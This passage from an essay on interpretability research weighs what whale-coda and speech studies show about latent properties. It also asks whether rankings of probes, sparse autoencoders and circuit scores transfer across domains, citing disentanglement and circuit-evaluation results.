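Only the result for average frequency stands out for its size. Three other bits reduce the number of clicks about as much as bit 1 increases it, so the case for bit 1 depends on the shape of the curves, because the effects of the other bits level off as their values rise. The evidence for bit 3 is the weakest, because bits 2 and 4 have slopes at least as large in the opposite direction, and Beguš and colleagues suspect that the effects of some bits on the property linked to bit 3 had not yet levelled off.

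They also trained a separate network with a six-bit code, and one bit again had the main effect on the number of clicks. The article doesn't show the same check for the two acoustic properties.

### How much did the speech results contribute?

The earlier work on speech shows that this kind of network can find structure in sound without labels, but not how often it encodes something that makes no difference to speakers. The third network only has to recover the code from the audio, so the generator could use any audible property, including one that depends on the individual whale or the recording conditions.

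Researchers could measure this risk by running the whole procedure on English speech and testing properties that distinguish words, such as voicing, alongside others that don't, such as the speaker's average pitch or background noise. The false-alarm rate would be the share of irrelevant properties that appeared to have their own bit. The earlier speech studies don't provide this rate because they pushed inputs to extreme values but didn't use the whale study's effect estimates.

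Beguš and colleagues argue that recovering the known properties of whale clicks makes the new ones more credible. It makes them only a little more credible, because the number of clicks, a known property, is probably the easiest to find in a series of clicks.

Later work on real codas provides better support. Following up the acoustic results, Beguš and other colleagues found that some codas have one peak in their frequency spectrum and others have two, which they compare to the difference between human vowels. In some codas the frequency also rises or falls from click to click, as in a diphthong. Both patterns occur independently of the traditional coda types. The researchers think the patterns come from resonance in the whales' air sacs and are little affected by the animals' movements. This is close to the top level of Sanchez and Yu's scheme, where an interpretation leads to a new investigation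 that confirms it.

The follow-up shows that the patterns exist in whale recordings, but not that whales attend to them. Beguš and colleagues explicitly limit their causal claims to the network. Biologists could test whether the patterns matter to whales by playing the animals codas that differ only in frequency and recording how they respond.

Beguš and colleagues also caution that researchers have to specify the candidate properties beforehand, and that software has to measure them in audio that gets noisier as the code values become more extreme. If nobody thinks of a property, the method can't find it. Phonologists can supply a list of candidates for speech, but for whales the researchers had to guess. Beguš and colleagues don't claim that a particular bit has a fixed meaning, since retraining can assign the same property to another bit.

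### From speech to text

Some interpretability researchers argue that the choice of domain matters little for the questions the field can currently answer, such as why networks develop separate modules or how they correct errors in their own activations. They expect the answers to be much the same in any real domain, though an invented one might produce networks that work in an unusual way. Speech is a real domain, so the argument applies to it. But the argument is about how networks work in general, so it gives less reason to trust the name that a method suggests for a particular latent in a language model.

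Others argue for starting with small networks whose task is fully known. The unsigned essay *the pea the mouse and the llm* compares them to Mendel's peas and laboratory mice, which are simple enough to study closely and complex enough to teach us something. It concedes that some mechanisms may appear only in large models, and proposes finding out later which principles also hold there. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, and doctors learn this from trials in people. But researchers may have no comparable trial to reveal when a method that works on speech gives a wrong description of a language model's hidden reasoning.

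A network can be hard to explain even when it is very small and its task is known. A January post on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) presents AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. Its creators had tried to fully understand one with 432 parameters and failed. They think the field has put too little effort into such slightly complex models, and their experience is a reason not to skip the simple cases.

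Phonology avoids part of the objection about scale, because its short list of features can be tested in fairly large networks. The large versions of WavLM and HuBERT have hundreds of millions of parameters. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) addresses scale within text by testing whether three interpretability tools carry over between 110 pairs of language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The earlier results it cites are mixed. SAE features recur across models, for instance, but maps from one model to another have failed across different domains of reasoning. Even if a tool carries over between all these models, that only shows that it transfers within text.

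### Do methods rank the same in different domains?

Researchers could answer part of the question by comparing how methods rank in several domains with known answers. They might score eight methods, including simple averages, probes and several SAE designs, on phonological features in a speech model, piece positions in a chess network, and grammatical categories and well-documented facts in a language model. If the same methods ranked highest in every domain, it would be reasonable to use phonology to choose a method for text. If the rankings were unrelated, success on phonology would be little help in choosing a method for other domains.

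The test would have to allow for noise. If each ranking changes when researchers repeat the experiment with new random seeds, the rankings for two domains can't agree perfectly either. A standard approximation is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated runs within each domain. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, even perfect underlying agreement would appear as a correlation of only about 0.65. Agreement in rank would also leave open whether the best method is good enough to rely on.

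Nobody appears to have run this test with phonology as one of the domains, though Chrupała and colleagues' comparison of probes and RSA could serve as the phonological part. The closest large comparison comes from research on disentanglement, which aims to train networks that represent separate properties of an image, such as an object's shape and position, by separate numbers. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) selected the training settings that scored best in one experiment and compared them with a randomly selected model in another:

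| Where the selected settings were tested | Trials in which they matched or beat a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same images, same score, new random seed | 80.7% |
| Other images, same score | 59.3% |
| Other images, other score | 54.9% |

One random choice would match or beat another at least half the time, so most of the advantage disappeared on other images. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that good settings seemed to transfer only between a set of simple shapes and a coloured version of it.

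*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) found better transfer. It compared simple simulated images, realistic simulated images and real photographs of the same kind of scene, and good settings transferred well on at least three scores. The studies' results are compatible if settings carry over between versions of one scene but much less between unrelated images. Transfer from phonology to text would then seem less likely, although these studies varied how networks were trained rather than how researchers interpreted them.

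*Pando* (2026) ranks interpretability methods by how accurately agents with different tools predict a model's decisions in scenarios about cars, movies and policies. The same three tools ranked highest in each scenario. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation was above 0.99 between cars and movies and 0.75 between cars and policies. But the scenarios differ mainly in how they frame the decision, so the comparison tests whether the ranking is stable more than whether it transfers to new domains.

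*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ranked four SAE designs on its own artificial data and on SynthSAEBench, and the TopK design recovered the features best on both. But conflicting results for the Matryoshka design on SynthSAEBench suggest that training settings can change the ranking, so a ranking test would have to vary the settings as well as the domain.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, whether a score is as reliable on natural models as on models with known mechanisms. They studied circuits, small sets of connected components thought to produce a behaviour. Researchers score a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's.

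Geng and colleagues made many circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of a reference circuit. They then counted how often the score preferred the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. They did this for ten InterpBench tasks, where the mechanism is known, and for four tasks in ordinary pretrained language models, where earlier researchers had proposed a circuit. These are the median error rates across tasks, worked out from their results:

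| What replaces the other signals | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from another prompt | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Average signals | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Zeros | 24.5% | 26.7% |

With two of the three replacements, the typical error rate was at least three times as high in the pretrained models as in the InterpBench models. Four tasks is a small sample, and some InterpBench tasks had higher error rates than some of the natural ones. Still, someone who had checked the score only where the mechanism was known would probably have underestimated the error rate elsewhere.
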